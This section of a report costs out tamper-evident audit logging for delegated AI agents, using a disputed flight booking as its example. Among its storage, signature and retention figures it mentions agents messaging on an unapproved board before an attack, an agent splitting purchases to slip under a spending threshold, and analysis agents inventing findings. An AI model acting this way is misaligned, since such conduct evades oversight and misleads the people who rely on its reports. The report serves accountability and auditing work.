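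Timestamps have similar rules. A court cannot reject one merely because it is unqualified, but a qualified timestamp carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data hasn't changed since. Qualified timestamps are probably easier for the agency than a qualified ledger, because it can keep its existing log and send only the hash of each session to a qualified provider. Qualified and unqualified providers can use the same technical format, so an auditor has to check the provider's status on an official EU list.

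These presumptions don't cover whether a record is true or whether the ledger is complete. If the agency recorded a false request, the traveller would still have to show that it was false when it was recorded.

Help Net Security goes too far in the other direction by claiming that logs have no value as evidence if someone could have altered them unnoticed. The article's author is developing a product that signs agents' logs. A court can still compare an editable log with other evidence, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared theirs. The agency's unsigned log would be fairly strong evidence if it contained an admission against the agency's interest.

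Erasing the text and the salt removes most of the benefit of a qualified timestamp. Courts would still presume that the hash existed on 14 May, but nobody could show that it was computed from a request for a cheap flight. The agency therefore has a good reason to keep both until the traveller can no longer sue, which may take years under some national laws. A data protection authority might accept this for a booking that has already led to a complaint, but it would be harder to justify for every search by every customer.

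## What it costs to make and keep the records

The booking agency has good reason to keep the text of a disputed request for years. Whether it can afford to keep the text for every task depends far more on the cost of storing that text than on the cost of the signatures and hashes that protect it.

Take a firm whose agents carry out a million delegated tasks a day. Liu and Yu measured 2,096 bytes of evidence for a task with one co-signed hand-off. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* puts standard storage in a single region at about $0.02 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) per month, or $0.24 per year. The firm's evidence would cost:

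```
evidence per day  = 1,000,000 × 2,096 bytes  = 2.1 GB
evidence per year = 365 × 2.1 GB             = 0.77 TB, or 712 GiB
price per year    = 712 GiB × $0.24          = $171
```

This is the price of storing a full year's evidence for another year. The firm pays about half as much while that evidence is still accumulating.

### Proof is cheap and content is expensive

The evidence contains only a hash of each output. To find out who dropped the word "cheap", an auditor also needs the messages, and probably the prompts and the tool results.

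*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data eight frameworks (software libraries for building agents) leave on disk. In the main test, an agent answered five questions about ten documents. OpenAI's Agents SDK left 0.33 MB per task and LangGraph left 5.10 MB, although either store was enough to reconstruct the conversation. The paper also covers a working system for supply-chain quotes that, according to its operator, had accumulated about 56 MB per round of work.

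If each of the firm's tasks left as much data, a year's records would cost this much to keep for a year:

| What the firm keeps | Size per task | Size per year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed evidence only | 2,096 bytes | 0.77 TB | $171 |
| Content, as stored by the Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 120 TB | $27,000 |
| Content, as stored by LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 1,860 TB | $416,000 |
| Content, at the quoting system's average | 56 MB | 20,400 TB | $4.6 million |

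Content clearly drives the cost. Even so, the LangGraph figure comes to only about a tenth of a cent per task.

The median task in the quoting system left 715 KB, but one in ten left at least 81 MB. A few large tasks therefore account for most of the bill, and a firm that budgets from its typical task will underestimate it. The size gap between proof and content is narrower when tasks are short. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports an average receipt of 1,876 bytes and a trace of 11,243 bytes, only six times as large. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), a trace of eight events compresses to about 1.1 KB, but the inputs to a model with a long context could make the total 10 to 100 times larger.

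Content takes up so much space partly because agents repeat it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that they repeatedly feed the same context to the model. If a framework also saves the whole conversation after every step, the store grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With n steps of equal length, it holds 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 pieces of text. After 200 steps, it holds 20,100 pieces, of which only 200 are new. In a test by Yu and colleagues, an agent checked a 2 KB file 200 times, and LangGraph stored 323 MB.

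The remedy is to store each block of text once and replace any repeats with its hash. This made the stores 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and every file passed the restoration checks. LangGraph's 5.10 MB fell to 0.50 MB, which would cut the firm's bill from $416,000 to about $41,000. However, if two travellers' records share a block, the firm can't erase it for one while it still needs it for the other.

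The firm should also avoid saving each record as its own file. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per thousand writes, so writing a million files a day would cost $5 a day, or $1,825 a year, over ten times the price of storing them. AWS bills every file in some of *Amazon S3*'s cheaper storage as at least 128 KB, about 60 times the size of one evidence record. Bundling thousands of records into each file avoids both charges, but the firm then has to erase a single record by rewriting the whole file or destroying that record's own encryption key.

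Keeping a full copy with an independent party roughly doubles the storage. In *Hearsay* (2026), an outside ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the agents' own records but used 2.78 times as much, because some agents rewrote their whole history file at every step and the recorder saved each version.

### One root for a million records

The firm can send an outside party much less data by sending only hashes. It can arrange a day's records in a Merkle tree and send just the root hash. A tree with 20 levels of pairing holds up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, and proving that one record belongs to it takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

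Storing a separate proof for every record would take 640 MB a day. The whole tree, about two million hashes, takes only 64 MB, and the firm can compute any proof from it later. A customer who doesn't expect the firm to cooperate in a dispute should ask for the proof straight away.

*Agent Flight Recorder* gives figures for one kind of outside proof, publishing roots on a blockchain. At the fees it assumes, one entry costs about $6.89 on Ethereum, or $0.0023 on a cheaper network built on top of it. For the firm's million tasks a day, this works out as follows:

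| A new root | Records under each root | Hashes in a proof | Yearly price, cheaper network | Yearly price, Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every record | 1 | 0 | $838,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Every minute | About 700 | 10 | $1,200 | $3.6 million |
| Every hour | About 42,000 | 16 | $20 | $60,000 |
| Every day | 1,000,000 | 20 | $0.84 | $2,500 |

The price depends on the number of roots, so a firm with ten times as many tasks would pay the same for hourly roots.

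Batching leaves a record unprotected until the next root is published. If the booking agency publishes a root at midnight, it has almost 14 hours to rewrite its record of the 10:05 purchase, and the root will match the new version. If it publishes a root every minute, it has at most a minute to make the change.

The agency could publish a batch's root after a minute or a thousand records, whichever comes first. It shouldn't wait for every batch to reach a fixed size, because on a quiet night that could leave a record exposed to tampering for hours. An agency could also publish late on purpose to gain more time to tamper, so somebody outside it has to check that the roots are published on schedule.

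The firm can publish important records immediately instead of holding them for a batch. If 1% of its tasks involved a payment and it published each of those records immediately, this would add about $8,400 a year on the cheaper network.

### How much detail to record

The firm also has to decide how often to write a record. The table uses the 512 bytes per event measured in *Agent Flight Recorder*, but the numbers of records per task are invented. Each level includes the records of the levels above it, and the price again covers storing a year's evidence for a year, without content.

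| One record per | Records per task | Evidence per day | Price | A question about the flight that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 | 0.5 GB | $42 | Which agent left out the word "cheap"? |
| Hand-off | 4 | 2 GB | $167 | Did the airline offer the agency an economy seat under €150? |
| Tool call | 50 | 26 GB | $2,100 | What did the agency's agent tell the traveller before the traveller approved the price? |
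| Message | 250 | 128 GB | $10,400 | Why did the model choose business class? |

A firm needs at least one record per hand-off to show who delegated what to whom. An investigator can answer the other questions only if the firm has also kept the content behind the hashes. Even a record of every message may not explain the model's choice, because the messages don't have to include its reasoning.

At the finest levels of detail, the cost of storing proof is no longer negligible. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a million runs a day, with a thousand records each, would produce about half a terabyte of evidence daily. Keeping a year of that evidence would cost about $42,000, as much as keeping LangGraph's deduplicated content. Tasks with a thousand recorded steps would probably also have much more content.

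Recording more detail needn't slow the agents down much. The same paper cites about 48 microseconds to add a record to a hash chain, compared with 8.3 milliseconds to scan content before an action. Having a language model also work out what the user authorised adds a model call.

### Keeping content only for important tasks

A firm could keep the evidence for every task but delete the content of most. If it kept content only for tasks that spend more than €500 or can't be undone, and these made up 2% of all tasks, the bill for content would fall from $416,000 to about $8,300 at LangGraph's 5.10 MB per task.

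The €640 ticket would meet this rule, so the agency would keep its records of the purchase. But the user's own agent may have been the one that dropped the word "cheap". Its message involved no spending, and the company behind that agent may never learn what the agency paid, so the company would delete the message under the same rule. The message's hash would survive, but nobody can recover the text from it.

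The agency could send a notice back along the chain asking every company to keep its records of trip-77. This works only if the other companies still have them, so each company should hold all content for a fixed period before it applies the rule. At 5.10 MB per task, a 30-day period costs the firm about $34,000 a year and a 90-day period about $103,000. With the 30-day period, a traveller who complains after six weeks would be too late.

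Some events look important only in hindsight. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an unapproved board for weeks. A rule that kept only records of payments and deletions would probably have discarded those messages. An agent could also evade a spending threshold by splitting a large purchase into several small ones. Keeping records of a random sample of the remaining tasks would help the firm estimate how often its rule misses something, but the sample probably wouldn't include a particular task that is later disputed.

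The firm should set its retention policy in advance and have software apply it. Otherwise the firm could delete an embarrassing message and claim that the policy required it.

Cost alone is a fairly weak reason to delete content. Google Cloud charges about $0.0012 per gibibyte per month for archive storage, so the firm could keep a year of LangGraph's content for about $25,000 a year. Archive storage has a minimum charge of 365 days, so deleting a file after a month saves nothing. Reading the whole archive back would cost about $87,000. Yu and colleagues worry less about the price of disks than about the obligations that come with retained data. Those obligations are the stronger reason for an agency to delete prompts that contain travellers' health details.

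### Co-signers, keys and old signatures

Two companies that co-sign a hand-off make about four signatures in total, because each signs both the hand-off and its own record. A million tasks a day would average 46 signatures per second. Liu and Yu don't measure key-storage services, and their prototype has no production system for replacing keys, so their results don't show what key management would cost a large company.

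Creating the whole co-signed record took only 11.6 milliseconds in a test on one laptop, so few users would notice the wait for a co-signer. An unavailable co-signer is a bigger problem. If the other company's signer was available 99.9% of the time, about 1,000 of the firm's tasks would fail or have to wait each day.

The firm must also keep old records verifiable after it replaces its keys. Someone checking a 2026 record in 2036 would need the public key that was valid in 2026, the dates when it was in use, and a record of any theft of the matching private key. If a thief steals the private key in June, a record dated May remains credible only if an outsider received its root in May. Otherwise, the thief could have written it.

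A record's format can also make it harder to verify, because a signature covers exact bytes and two programs may write the same record differently. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a binary format with fixed rules because JSON, a common text format, lets programs write decimal numbers and order fields differently. Liu and Yu's prototype relies on one programming language's way of writing JSON. A checker written years later in another language might reject a genuine record, so the firm should keep the original bytes or the original software.

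Algorithms may also weaken. If somebody learned to forge signatures, an old record would still be credible as long as its root was public beforehand and the hash function remained secure. If the hash function itself started to weaken, the firm would have to do the following before it failed:

1. Hash all the stored content again with a stronger function.
2. Build a new tree that contains both the old records and the new hashes.
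3. Send the new root to an outside party.

The firm can't do this for content it has deleted. It could protect the old hash with a new one, but once the old function failed, someone might produce a different text that matches the old hash.

The European edition of AWS's *Amazon S3* lists about €0.0034 per gigabyte for recomputing the checksums of stored files, which gives a rough idea of the price of step 1. At that rate, a year of LangGraph's content would cost about €6,000, plus a small charge per file, and a year of signed evidence would cost less than €3. The staff who plan and test the change would probably cost more.

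There is little evidence about checking records over the long term. The timings from Liu and Yu and from *Agent Flight Recorder* cover newly made records. *Proof of Execution* leaves even a test of replaying records over a 30-day archive to future work.

### The labour of reading

Software can check a signature in milliseconds, but a person needs much longer to work out what went wrong in a multi-agent run. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts needed about 31 minutes per run when runs averaged 33 steps, and about 14 minutes when they averaged eight.

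If one in 10,000 of the firm's tasks led to a dispute, the firm would have 100 disputes to investigate each day. Assigning one reader to each dispute, at 31 minutes per dispute and $20 an hour, would cost about $377,000 a year, over 2,000 times the price of storing the signed evidence. Experienced investigators would charge more. The firm would need about 65,000 people working eight hours a day to read every task.

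One reader may not be enough to diagnose a failed run. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three people spent a total of 84.3 hours identifying the agent and step at fault in failed runs, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their judgements. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that this labour cost $9.20 per run, assuming $20 an hour. At the same rate, it estimates 115 minutes and $38 per run for another dataset, which had one main reader and four rounds of checking.

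Well-chosen fields reduce the time spent searching records. *Agent Flight Recorder* simulates an incident in which an investigator wants to know whether one agent delegated a destructive action to another. A text search for "delegation" returned 13 events, only one of them relevant, while following the parent-event field returned just the relevant one. The test used a single invented log, but the advantage should grow with larger logs.

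After finding the right record, a company still has to work out who was at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method in the 2025 study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models are probably better, but METR's analysis agents still left out data and invented differences when they read the Hugging Face transcripts in 2026. A company that uses a model to decide who pays for a €640 ticket should therefore have a person check the answer.
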